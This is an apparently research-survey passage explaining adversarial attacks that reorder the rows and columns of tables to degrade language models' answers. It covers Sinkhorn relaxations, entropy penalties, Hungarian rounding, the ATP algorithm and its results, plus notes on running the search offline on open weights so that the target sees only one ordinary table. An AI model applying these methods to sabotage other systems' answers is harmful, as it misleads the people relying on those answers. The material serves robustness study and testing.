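A weight of 10 makes the penalty large because the formula sums the entropy over all the entries. For a table with ten data rows and five columns, the two entropies can total 31, which makes a penalty of about 310. By comparison, a three-token answer has a loss of only 14 when each token has a probability of 0.01. The penalty probably causes most of the movement in such a search, except near the even blend, where the entropy is almost flat and the loss can set the first direction.

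The ablation is only indirect evidence about the rounding gap. Dong and colleagues give the gap as their reason for the penalty, but they don't report the loss before and after rounding. Without those two numbers, it is hard to tell whether the penalty works by closing the gap or by steering the search to a different ordering.

### Lowering the temperature

The older way to sharpen a soft ordering is to lower the temperature in the Sinkhorn operator. Dong and colleagues found that they needed a temperature of 0.05 or less to get close enough to a hard ordering, and that temperatures this low made the computation unstable, especially in the 16-bit number formats that language models often use.

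This happens because of the number formats. The largest number in float16 is 65,504, or about $e^{11}$, so at a temperature of 0.05 any score above 0.55 overflows when the program exponentiates it. The bfloat16 format has a much wider range but keeps only two or three significant digits. It rounds 0.999 to 1, which makes the gradient zero in the two-item case because the gradient contains the factor $D_{11}(1-D_{11})$. A program could avoid much of this by running the Sinkhorn rounds on logarithms in 32-bit numbers and converting only the finished matrix, since the matrices are tiny next to the model. The gradient would still be close to zero almost everywhere, as it is at any low temperature.

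A low temperature also doesn't guarantee a hard ordering when the search can adjust the scores freely. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.05 multiplies them by 20, and the search can undo this by making the scores smaller. In the two-item example, it can reach the blend at $t=0.51$ at any temperature. The temperature changes how far each step moves the soft ordering but not which soft ordering maximizes the objective, whereas the entropy penalty changes the objective itself.

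Mena and colleagues considered whether the temperature might be redundant for this reason, but found that it matters in practice. Their network reassembled photographs of faces cut into 25 pieces. It misplaced 21 percent of the pieces at a well-chosen temperature, 36 percent at 0.01 and 50 percent at 100. They suggest that training settles in different regions at different temperatures.

Random noise makes a low temperature more effective, because the search can shrink the scores but not the noise. With two tied items and standard Gumbel noise, $D_{11}$ is between 0.05 and 0.95 in about 53 percent of draws at a temperature of 0.3, 19 percent at 0.1 and 6 percent at 0.03. At 0.03, the model therefore almost always receives something close to a real ordering.

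Chen and colleagues tested these three temperatures in *PEARL*, where a network proposes harmful orders of worked examples while the language model trains to withstand them. Across all three temperatures, with either 80 or 200 Sinkhorn rounds, the trained model's average score stayed between 55.4 and 55.8, and its score on the worst ordering between 39.6 and 40.6. Even 0.03, which is within the range that Dong and colleagues found unstable, did no visible harm.

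The two findings are probably compatible, though they look contradictory. Size explains little of the difference between them, even though *PEARL* trained on up to five examples and the tables average ten or more rows. If every item scores 1 point higher in its own slot than in the others, giving it a weight of 0.99 there requires a temperature of 0.167 with five items and 0.147 with ten. Eisenberg and Lindenbaum also found that a single temperature schedule works well on lists much longer than a typical prompt's. Their network learned to sort 50 numbers perfectly without seeing correct answers, and failed badly only at around 300.

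The entropy penalty is a better explanation. Chen and colleagues kept their penalty at a weight of 1 throughout the temperature tests, so it may have done most of the sharpening and left the temperature with little effect. Dong and colleagues were describing what happens when the temperature alone does the sharpening. *PEARL* also trains its network over 246 steps, which is long enough for the network to learn larger scores if the temperature is high, while the attack on tables starts afresh on each table and takes 20 steps.

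The measurements differ as well. Chen and colleagues measured the language model's performance after training, and a model may learn about as much from a mediocre opponent as from a strong one. Their result therefore does not show that an attack on a fixed model would be equally insensitive to temperature. Dong and colleagues do not compare the two methods directly either, because their ablation varies the penalty but not the temperature.

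*PEARL* also has some evidence on the penalty's weight. Chen and colleagues introduced the penalty to stop the network from producing nearly uniform blends, which blur the examples together. They tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 and tracked the size of the network's gradients, which was small at 0.3, peaked at 1 and fell at the higher weights. They conclude that 1 to 3 is the best range. But large gradients don't necessarily mean harmful orderings, so this is weaker evidence than the scores on tables.

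### Rounding to the nearest ordering

Neither a penalty nor a low temperature makes the entries exactly zero or one, so the attacker still has to round. Taking the largest entry in each row can fail, as in this soft ordering of items *a*, *b* and *c*:

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.45&0.05\\0.45&0.20&0.35\\0.05&0.35&0.60\end{pmatrix}$$

Taking the largest entry for each position gives *a, a, c*, which repeats *a* and omits *b*. Repeatedly choosing the largest entry still available gives *a, b, c*, which is a valid ordering but not the closest to $D$. Dong and colleagues choose the permutation matrix $P$ that maximises $\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}D_{ij}$, the sum of the chosen entries. This matrix also has the smallest squared distance from $D$. Here *a, b, c* has a sum of 1.30 and *b, a, c* has 1.50, the highest of the six possible orderings.

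The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best permutation without trying them all:

1. Turn weights into costs by subtracting every entry from the largest one, 0.60.
2. Subtract the smallest cost in each row from that row, then do the same for each column. This lowers the total cost of every ordering by the same amount, so the best ordering stays the best.
3. Look for an ordering that uses only zeros. If there is none, shift costs between rows and columns until one appears.

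For the matrix above, the first two steps give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0.15&0.55\\0.15&0.40&0.25\\0.55&0.25&0\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.45\\0&0.20&0.10\\0.55&0.20&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The only complete ordering that uses only zeros takes *b* from the first row, *a* from the second and *c* from the third. The running time grows with the cube of the number of items, but it is negligible for a table with ten rows.

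Mena and colleagues apply the same algorithm to the scores $\theta$ rather than to the soft ordering. This is equivalent to choosing the ordering with the largest product of entries in $D$, whereas Dong and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum. The two methods usually agree, but they can differ when the ordering with the largest sum includes a very small entry, which makes its product small.

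Neither version uses the language model. *A Sampling Strategy for Projecting to Permutations in the Graph Matching Problem* (2016) describes the usual justification, an intuition that a permutation close to the best soft solution is a good candidate. The paper proposes sampling candidates instead of relying on one. An attacker could do the same by adding noise to the scores several times, rounding each result, and keeping the ordering with the highest loss.

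The orderings that make up the soft ordering are also candidates. The matrix above is 45 percent *b, a, c*, 35 percent *a, c, b*, 15 percent *a, b, c* and 5 percent *c, b, a*. Running the model on all four would show which is worst, and would take three more runs than testing only the nearest one.

### Using real orderings during the search

Another approach is to round at every step, so that the model never receives a blend. Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so this requires a *straight-through gradient*. The program computes the loss with the hard ordering, then passes the gradient back as though the rounding had not happened. *PermLLM* (Zou, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compress language models, not to attack them. It reordered the columns of a model's weight matrices so that removing some of the weights would do less damage. A soft ordering would have changed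 the weights as well as moving them, so *PermLLM* rounded with the Hungarian algorithm on every forward pass.

Straight-through gradients remove the rounding gap, because every loss the program computes belongs to a real ordering. The gradient can still mislead, because it describes small moves towards blends. In the two-item example, the slope is −7.4 at *a, b* and 7.8 at *b, a*. The gradient at each ordering pushes the search towards the other, so $t$ hovers around one half and the rounded ordering keeps flipping. The search still visits both orderings, so a program that records the worst one it finds would return *a, b*. The attack on tables instead returns the ordering from its last step.

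Nerem, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Extensions with Rounding Guarantees for Combinatorial Optimization over Permutations*, avoid the misleading slope by changing how they score a soft ordering. They break it down into hard orderings and take the weighted average of their losses:

$$F(D) = w_1L(P_1) + \dots + w_kL(P_k)$$

At least one ordering in the average has a loss as high as $F(D)$, so rounding to the worst one never lowers the loss. In the two-item example, $F$ is $1+0.2t$, and the hump disappears. A soft ordering can be written as a weighted average of permutations in many ways, so the method puts all permutations in a fixed sequence and always subtracts the first one that fits. This makes the weights change continuously with $D$. The search can still get stuck at local optima, in which case the method changes the sequence and continues.

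The drawback is the number of model runs. The average can contain up to $n^2-n+1$ orderings, which is 91 for ten rows and 21 for five columns. Combining every row ordering with every column ordering could take 1,911 runs for a single step, compared with one for a soft ordering. Nerem and colleagues tested the method on route planning and two problems of ordering the nodes of a graph, where the objective takes little computation. For language models, the method's main advantage may be that the gradient comes from the weights $w_i$ and not from inside the model, so the search needs only the loss of each ordering.

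## Access to embeddings, position IDs and attention masks

Nerem and colleagues' method could work from outside the model, but the attacks on worked examples and on tables send the soft ordering through the network, which takes more control over the input than a text prompt gives. Normally a program called a *tokenizer* gives each token a whole number, which the model uses to look up the embedding. A blend of two tokens has no such number, so during the search the attacker skips the tokenizer, computes the blended vectors and feeds them to the network in place of the usual embeddings. Software for open models generally allows this. In *PEARL*, too, the permutation matrix acts on the embeddings, although Chen and colleagues' diagram shows it moving pieces of text, for simplicity.

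### Two rows inside the model

Suppose a table lists cities and their populations in millions. Row A is "Lima, 10" and row B is "New York City, 8". If each word, number and comma is one token, row A has three tokens and row B has five. Blending needs rows of equal length, so the program adds two empty slots to row A. Take a soft ordering that puts 70 percent of A and 30 percent of B in the first slot:

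$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The model then receives these ten vectors:

| Token | First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 *Lima* + 0.3 *New* | 0.3 *Lima* + 0.7 *New* |
| 2 | 0.7 *comma* + 0.3 *York* | 0.3 *comma* + 0.7 *York* |
| 3 | 0.7 *10* + 0.3 *City* | 0.3 *10* + 0.7 *City* |
| 4 | 0.7 *empty* + 0.3 *comma* | 0.3 *empty* + 0.7 *comma* |
| 5 | 0.7 *empty* + 0.3 *8* | 0.3 *empty* + 0.7 *8* |

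The program pairs tokens by counting from the start of each row, so a comma mixes with *York* and a population mixes with *City*.

The empty slots also have vectors, either all zeros or the embedding of some special token. With zeros, the last position of the first slot holds 0.3 times the vector for *8*. But Llama and Qwen models rescale each vector to a standard length before the first attention layer, which at least partly undoes this scaling. A number's vector can therefore have much the same effect when multiplied by a small weight as it does at full size.

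When columns move as well as rows, the program has to pad every cell to the same length. Tables in the WTQ dataset average ten rows by five columns. If the longest cell in a table that size has 12 tokens, the 50 cells take up 600 positions, many of them empty.

### Why the mask needs a real ordering

With A first, the padding mask is 11100 for the first slot and 11111 for the second. With B first it is 11111 and 11100. Blending the two masks in the same proportions as the embeddings gives

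$$1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0.3,\ 0.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0.7,\ 0.7$$

A fractional value such as 0.3 has no meaning in an ordinary padding mask. If the program treats every non-zero entry as "visible", the model attends to ten tokens, but the real table has eight in either order.

Keeping the original mask throughout fails in a different way. If the search moves towards putting B first, the old mask still hides the last two positions of the first slot, which now hold most of the figure for New York's population. The loss then rises because most of the number is hidden, which can't happen in a real reordering.

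The program can avoid both problems by rounding the soft ordering to the nearest hard one and building the mask from that. In the example, this puts A first and hides the last two positions of the first slot. Some distortion remains because row B's comma and its *8* each have a weight of 0.3 in the hidden positions, so only 0.7 of each is visible, while every other token is fully visible. Sinkhorn's guarantee that each item keeps a total weight of 1 therefore fails slightly wherever rows differ in length. The distortion shrinks as the soft ordering approaches a hard one.

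Position IDs raise the same problem. When A comes first, its three tokens normally get IDs 0 to 2 and B's five tokens get 3 to 7. When B comes first, its tokens get 0 to 4 and A's get 5 to 7.

### Soft embeddings with hard positions and masks

Dong and colleagues use a hybrid. They apply the soft matrices to the embeddings and hard permutations to the position IDs and attention masks. Write $E$ for the grid of cell embeddings, $I$ for the grid of position IDs and $M$ for the padding mask. If $P_r$ and $P_c$ are the permutation matrices that the Hungarian algorithm derives from $D_r$ and $D_c$, the model receives

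$$D_r E D_c, \qquad P_r I P_c, \qquad P_r M P_c$$

The embeddings can be soft because they are already vectors of real numbers. Rounding blocks the gradient, so the backward pass treats the IDs and the mask as constants, and the gradient reaches the parameters only through the embeddings. For a single list of rows, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_{ij}} = \sum_k g_{ik}\cdot e_{jk}$$

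where $e_{jk}$ is the embedding of token $k$ in row $j$, and $g_{ik}$ is the gradient of the loss at position $k$ of slot $i$. Each of these numbers estimates how quickly the loss would change if slot $i$ held a little more of row $j$. One backward pass computes every $g_{ik}$, so a table with ten rows yields 100 estimates at once.

How much this gradient leaves out depends on the lengths of the rows. If all rows had the same number of tokens, and the program numbered the positions from the start each time, the position IDs and the attention mask would be the same under every ordering. Reordering would then change only the embeddings, so the gradient would leave nothing out. With rows of different lengths, moving a long row to the front also shifts the IDs of the rows behind it and moves the empty slots, and the gradient doesn't account for either change.

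A made-up example shows how this can mislead the search. Let $t$ be the weight of row A in the first slot. Suppose the embeddings contribute $1-0.1t$ to the loss, and the shifted IDs add 0.6 whenever rounding puts A first. The loss is then 1.5 for the order A, B and 1.0 for B, A. The slope is −0.1 on both sides of the jump, so a gradient search for the highest loss lowers $t$ and ends at B, A, the less harmful order. How often this happens with real tables is unknown.

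Blending also weakens the causal mask. In a real prompt with row A first, row A's tokens cannot use information from row B. In the example they can, because every vector in the first slot already contains 30 percent of a token or separator from row B. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (Sato, Kawamoto and Kera, 2025) reports a more serious version of this problem in a search for the best order in which a model should write out the steps of a calculation. A soft permutation, trained together with the model, blended in the tokens that the model had to predict. This leaked information between positions and undermined next-token prediction, so the search used hard orders instead. An attack on a table keeps the correct answer out of the blend, so the model can't copy it, but early rows can still use information from later ones.

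### Do position IDs travel with the cells?

"Permuting the position IDs" can mean two different things. Each cell might carry its old IDs to its new place, or the program might number the tokens afresh once the cells have moved. The tokenized text of the final table always gets fresh IDs. For the two-row table, with a question whose first token has ID 8, the options are:

| | Original order A, B | B, A with carried IDs | B, A with fresh IDs |
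|---|---|---|---|
| IDs of row A | 0–2 | 0–2 | 5–7 |
| IDs of row B | 3–7 | 3–7 | 0–4 |
| Row that can attend to the other | B | A | A |
| Distance from *Lima* to the question | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Distance from *New* to the question | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Rotary encoding makes the difference between the last two columns large. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, write the attention score between a token with ID $m$ and an earlier token with ID $n$ as

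$$\langle R(m)\,q,\ R(n)\,k\rangle = q^{\top}R(n-m)\,k$$

Here $q$ and $k$ are the vectors that attention compares, and $R(m)$ is the rotation for position $m$. Only the difference $n-m$ affects the score. If the cells keep their position IDs when they are reordered, these differences stay the same, and so does every score between two cells in the first layer.

The move still changes which scores the causal mask hides, because the mask depends on the tokens' places in the sequence. In the original order, B's tokens attend to A, and the mask hides the scores of A's tokens attending to B. After the swap, the reverse is true. *Lima* then attends to *New*, whose position ID is three higher than its own. In ordinary training the causal mask hides every such pair, so the model has never learned to use these scores.

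The question comes after the table and can attend to all of it in either order. With carried IDs, the question's first-layer attention scores for the cells do not change, so a one-layer model would give the same answer for every ordering. In a deeper model, the order matters only because each cell's vector depends on which other cells it can attend to.

A search that used carried IDs would therefore optimise one input and deliver another, even if the soft ordering became completely hard. This error would add to the rounding gap. It would matter most for *attention heads* (the parallel attention computations within a layer) that attend by position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) calls a head positional if its scores stay the same when the content moves through fixed positions, and symbolic if its scores follow the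 content. The paper proves that no head can be both on the same input unless it spreads its attention evenly, and reports heads close to each type in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the final text, a positional head attends to the same position as before, which now holds a different row. With carried IDs, it attends to the same row as before, because the ID has moved with the row. The search would then miss one of the most obvious ways a new order can mislead a model.

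Some evidence suggests that the causal mask alone conveys little about position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes models trained on data in which the important content came near the start or near the end. Models with rotary encoding could learn a bias towards either position, while those with the causal mask and no position encoding learned only the bias towards the start. Models under attack do have position encoding, so this evidence is only suggestive.

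In pretrained models, Ruscio and colleagues measured how much a token's absolute position adds to relative distance in explaining attention scores, using passages of 256 tokens. The effect was strongest for the first five tokens, about a quarter as strong for the next few, and small beyond the first 25. Among the first five tokens, they attribute 80 percent of the effect to the causal mask in Qwen, 62 percent in Llama and 49 percent in Mistral. Most cells of a typical table come after the first 25 tokens, so with carried IDs the search would mainly find out which cells should be able to attend to which.

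Dong and colleagues describe applying a hard permutation to the IDs, which fits carried IDs better if read literally. But programs often compute IDs by counting the visible entries of the padding mask. If theirs permutes the mask and then counts again, the IDs are fresh. The paper doesn't specify which method it uses, but the promised code should settle this. One could also test it by computing the loss of a finished hard ordering twice, once through the attack's own inputs and once from plain text. With fresh IDs, the two losses should agree apart from rounding errors and any tokens that split differently at the edges of cells. The damage to answers on the reordered tables is real in either case, but the IDs affect how well the gradient predicted it.

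### Relaxing positions and masks

An attacker could also leave the embeddings unchanged and relax the position IDs and the mask to continuous values. The angles in rotary position embeddings can take any value, so position 2.5 is as well defined as position 2, and the loss has a gradient with respect to position.

In *RePo*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with learned token positions. A small network inside the model, trained by gradient, uses each token's current vector to give it a real-valued position, separately for each attention head. They continued the training of two OLMo-2 models on 50 billion tokens. On questions about tables, the model with 1 billion parameters gave exactly correct answers 26.7 percent of the time, compared with 24.4 percent with ordinary rotary positions. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 37.6 and 33.5 percent. The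 method applies only after the first third of the layers. It keeps the original causal order, because sorting the tokens by their new positions would have forced the model to redo stored computations at every step.

RePo's models were trained with fractional positions, but the model under attack was not. Urrutia and colleagues mention earlier work that squeezed position IDs closer together to fit longer texts, and even that required a little further training. An ordinary model might therefore make mistakes at position 2.5 simply because it was never trained on fractional positions.

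The causal mask can have a gradient too. Blørstad, Parviainen and Lunde (2026), in *Learning the Structure of Triangular Transport Maps*, worked with statistical models that predict each variable in a dataset from the variables before it, and they wanted to learn the best order. They give each variable a score, sort the scores, and add up the rows of the permutation matrix one at a time. For the order *c, a, b* this gives

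$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Row $k$ of the result marks the first $k$ variables in the order, so the result works as a causal mask for that order. The model always uses the hard mask, while a straight-through gradient updates the scores through SoftSort. The real datasets had between 6 and 43 variables, which is about the number of rows in a table, but none of the models tested was a language model.

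Language models can also accept an *additive mask*, which adds a number to each attention score. Adding zero leaves a token fully visible, adding minus infinity hides it, and adding $\log w$ multiplies its weight by $w$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) uses this mask to make each token's presence continuous, but does not relax its position.

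These pieces could fit together into an attack on orderings. Give each row $i$ a score $s_i$, and let the weight of "row $i$ comes before row $j$" be

$$w_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\tau}\right)$$

If row $j$ has $\ell_j$ tokens, row $i$ starts at position $\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ji}\,\ell_j$, the expected number of tokens before it. When a token in row $i$ attends to a token in row $j$, the mask adds $\log w_{ji}$ to the score. In the two-row table with $w_{AB}=0.7$, row A starts at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and row B at 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The mask adds −0.36 when B attends to A and −1.20 when A attends to B. As each weight approaches zero or one, the input approaches the real table with newly assigned position IDs.

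This design needs no padding, and the gradient covers both positions and the mask. It also avoids the main weakness of blended embeddings, which is that the search can raise the loss by making the rows illegible. But the intermediate inputs would still be strange, because row A would occupy positions 1.5 to 3.5 and row B positions 2.1 to 6.1. The rows would overlap and each could attend to the other, which never happens in a decoder-only model. A rounding gap would probably remain. No published attack seems to use this design, so it is hard to say whether it would beat the hybrid.

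### What each attack needs

Attacks on orderings differ in what the attacker needs from the victim model, whether the attacker must know the correct answer, and how many orderings the victim model must generate a text answer for.

| Attack | Access to the victim | Correct answer | Orderings sent as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on one prompt | gradients at the embeddings | needed | 1 |
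| Label-free gradient search | gradients at the embeddings | not needed | 1 |
| Proposal network, in training | gradients at the embeddings | needed | none |
| Proposal network, once trained | text only | needed | 1 |
| Search guided by the loss | output probabilities | needed | 1 per trial |
| Worst of 20 random orderings | text only | needed | 20 |
| Exhaustive search | text only | needed | *n*! |
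| Reversal or a single shuffle | text only | not needed | 1 |

The proposal network is the one from *PEARL*. Its input includes the correct answer even after training, so an attacker must already know that answer to use the network on a new prompt. Searches that use only text also need a reference answer, because without one the attacker cannot determine which ordering did the most harm.

If a company runs an unmodified open model, an attacker can download the same weights, run the gradient search offline and send the resulting ordering as a single text prompt. The company would see one ordinary table, whereas twenty shuffles of the same table in a row might look suspicious.

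Every attack in the table also needs control of the input order. A tester has this automatically. An outsider who publishes a table on a web page controls the order of its rows and columns, but usually doesn't know what question someone will ask about it, and the loss depends on that question. The attacker could average the loss over several likely questions, though one ordering may not harm the answers to all of them. If the victim's software sorts the rows before building the prompt, the attacker loses control of the order.

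### Searching without the correct answer

The label-free search drops the correct answer and pushes the model away from its own original output. Dong and colleagues use the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With $p$ for the model's probabilities on the original table and $q$ for those on the reordered one, it can be written as

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

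Suppose the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original table. If an ordering changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. If it reverses them to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. The original order has a divergence of zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero. A search starting there would not move, so it has to start elsewhere, such as from an even blend.

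The label-free search lost little of the attack's strength on WTQ. The table gives the average agreement with the reference answers:

| Victim model | Original table | Attack without the answer | Attack with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| TableLLM-8B | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
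| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Without the correct answer, the attack did between 82 and 90 percent of the damage it did with it. When the model starts out right, its own output is close to the correct answer, so the searches with and without the answer push in nearly the same direction. The models get many of the questions wrong to begin with, but those questions have little score left to lose. Pushing a model away from a wrong answer could also lead it to the right one, and these accidental corrections may explain part of the remaining difference.

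The correct answer is therefore the easiest requirement to drop, but the label-free search still needs gradients. Hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accept text, images and similar content, but not embeddings, position IDs or attention masks, and they return no gradients. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens in the answer they generate, but a loss-guided search needs the probability of the correct answer, which may not be among those tokens. For this reason, Dong and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 only with random orders, reversals and an evolutionary search, which mixes and mutates the most harmful orderings it has found so far.

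## The attack on tables, step by step

Open models provide gradients, so Dong and colleagues could run their full search, Adversarial Table Permutation (ATP), on them. ATP combines the Sinkhorn operator, the entropy penalty, the Hungarian algorithm and the hybrid input.

### The algorithm

ATP takes a table, a question and the correct answer, and works as follows:

1. Choose starting values for the two parameter matrices, $\theta_r$ for rows and $\theta_c$ for columns.
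2. Apply the Sinkhorn operator to both and fix the header in place. This gives the soft orderings $D_r$ and $D_c$.
3. Round both to the nearest hard orderings, and use those to rearrange the position IDs and the attention mask.
4. Run the model on the blended embeddings and the question, and compute the loss $L$ on the correct answer.
5. Subtract the entropy penalties, which gives the objective $J = L - \lambda_1 h(D_r) - \lambda_2 h(D_c)$. Both weights are 10.
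6. Compute the gradient of $J$ and update both parameter matrices with Adam, a standard optimisation method.
7. After 20 rounds of steps 2 to 6, round the final soft orderings and write out the table.

Adam divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the step's length depends mainly on a setting called the learning rate and much less on how steep the objective is.

A made-up table with two data rows shows how soon the entropy penalty outweighs the loss. Let $t$ be the weight of row A in the first slot, and suppose the search starts from the even blend, $t=0.5$, where the loss has a slope of 0.8, so putting A first is more harmful. The loss alone sets the first direction, because the entropy is flat at $t=0.5$. With a learning rate of 0.1, Adam raises two of the four scores by 0.1 and lowers the other two by 0.1, which moves $t$ to 0.55. There the penalty has a slope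 of $2 \times 10 \times \log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 4, which is five times the slope of the loss. From the second step on, the loss would have to change sharply to reverse the search.

If real tables behave like this, ATP chooses much of the ordering in the first few steps, and the starting values and learning rate matter a lot. The paper gives neither. With ten data rows, a row needs a score about 6.8 higher in one slot than in the others to get a weight of 0.99 there. Twenty Adam steps can widen that gap by roughly 40 times the learning rate, so a search starting from the even blend needs a learning rate of about 0.17 or more. At 0.001, a common default, the soft ordering would barely change.

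### Questions, tables and models

The questions come from three public datasets. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, Pasupat and Liang (2015) built WTQ from Wikipedia tables with at least eight rows and five columns. Crowd workers wrote the questions from prompts that encouraged calculation and comparison, and other workers answered them. For *TAT-QA*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) collected tables and surrounding text from company financial reports. *FeTaQA* (2021) also uses Wikipedia tables, but its reference answers are written-out explanations instead of single names or numbers.

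Dong and colleagues follow the set-up of *TableLLM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which presents a model trained specifically for work with tables. That set-up keeps only tables under 500 tokens and adds a machine-written description to each WTQ and FeTaQA table. The ATP paper doesn't report the size of its test sets, but those in *TableLLM* contain 633 questions for WTQ, 800 for TATQA and 753 for FeTaQA.

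To remove order-sensitive questions, Dong and colleagues searched for words such as "first", "last" and "top", and people then checked the matches. This removed 3.0 percent of WTQ, none of TATQA and 0.6 percent of FeTaQA. The filter may have missed a few, because questions that depend on which row comes next, such as "who came before …?", need not contain any of the keywords. Pasupat and Liang found that 5.5 percent of 200 random WTQ questions were of this kind. Some of these have the same answer in any row order because the table has a date column. The rest are probably too few to explain much of the damage.

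TATQA has a different problem, because ATP holds only the first row in place. In Zhu and colleagues' sample table, the first row contains only the unit, "(in millions)". The years are in the second row and the total is at the bottom. A legal permutation could move the years into the middle of the figures. No cell would be lost, but a person might also struggle to see which row labels the columns. Some rearrangements of TATQA tables are therefore not quite as harmless as the definition assumes.

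The victims were ten open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters:

- Llama-3.1-8B, with and without training to follow instructions
- four sizes of Qwen2.5
- two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning
- CodeLlama-7B, a programming model
- TableLLM-8B, the model from the *TableLLM* paper

All ten date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

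### Scoring the answers

Gemini-2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1. It was given the question, the reference answer and the victim model's answer, but not the table, because the order of the rows might have affected its scores.

To check the judge, Dong and colleagues drew 500 examples from the three datasets, ran a model on the original and attacked versions of each, and had ten people rate the answers. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the average human ratings was about 0.85, where 1 would mean they ranked the answers identically. ROUGE-L, an older measure based on shared words, matched the human ratings much less closely. But rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their size. The judge gave one fully correct answer 0.9, so an average of 0.46 does not mean the model got 46 percent of the questions right.

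### Rows, columns and both together

ATP can also search over rows alone or columns alone by leaving the other order as it was. The table gives the average scores for the two strongest open models and for all ten together:

| Dataset | Victim model | Original | Rows only | Columns only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| WTQ | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
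| WTQ | Average of ten | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| TATQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| TATQA | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| TATQA | Average of ten | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| FeTaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| FeTaQA | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| FeTaQA | Average of ten | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

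The joint attack cuts the average score by a little over half on WTQ and TATQA and by 45 percent on FeTaQA. The smaller effect on FeTaQA may come from its longer reference answers. Many words in these answers depend on style rather than on the table, so the search can raise the loss by making the reference wording less likely, which would not affect the judge's score.

Larger models are not clearly safer. On WTQ, the joint attack cuts the smallest Qwen model's score by 71 percent and the largest's by 45 percent, but on TATQA the smallest model loses the smallest share. An earlier study, *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (2024), found that larger, newer and instruction-tuned models were more robust, but it swapped rows and columns and transposed whole tables without searching for the worst case. Instruction tuning raises Llama's starting score on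 WTQ from 0.26 to 0.46, but ATP cuts the scores of both versions by about half.

### Why columns matter more

Across the ten models and three datasets, the column attack was stronger than the row attack in 25 of 30 comparisons and tied in the other five, even though there are far fewer column orders to choose from. Ten rows can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, but five columns in only 120. A typical TATQA table has four columns and therefore only 24 column orders, so a tester could try them all.

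Dong and colleagues suggest that the cause is that programs write tables out one row at a time. Moving a column changes the text of every row, including the header, while moving a row leaves the text inside each row intact.

The causal mask probably adds to this. In most tables, the first column names what the row describes. If that column moves to the end, the mask prevents the model from using the name when it processes the row's numbers. Moving whole rows doesn't cause this problem because the order within each row stays the same.

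The machine-written descriptions may also contribute. Dong and colleagues print only one full prompt, and its description lists the columns in their original order, so moving a column makes the description and the table disagree. But this can't be the main reason, because the column effect is largest on TATQA, where the tables keep their original accompanying text from the financial reports. Financial tables also follow a strong convention of putting line items on the left and years in sequence to the right, and a model may rely on it.

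Row order still matters, including in newer models. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find every row with an error that could affect the answer to a question. GPT-5 Mini found all of these rows in 43.9 percent of cases when they were grouped at the front of the table and in 60.6 percent when they were grouped at the back. Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 each improved by about 12 points with the same change. Spreading the rows out while keeping their average position the same lowered the rate by 8 to 16 points. Finding errors is a different task from answering questions, but the results suggest that a row attack could exploit how early the relevant rows come and how far apart they are.

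### Why the two effects do not add up

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WTQ, the row attack lowers the score by 0.11, the column attack by 0.15 and the joint attack by 0.24, slightly less than the sum of the separate drops. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on FeTaQA, the separate drops are 0.02 and 0.05, but the joint drop is 0.19, which is more than their sum. Across the 30 cases, the joint drop is larger than the sum in 24, equal in two and smaller in four.

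One likely reason is that the answer changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the correct one. Suppose the correct answer leads the best wrong answer by 3 points on the model's internal scale, and the worst row order and the worst column order each cut that lead by 2. Neither order changes the answer alone, but together they do. The joint search also covers more layouts, about 435 million for a table with ten data rows and five columns, and the worst one may combine a row order and a column order that are both harmless separately.

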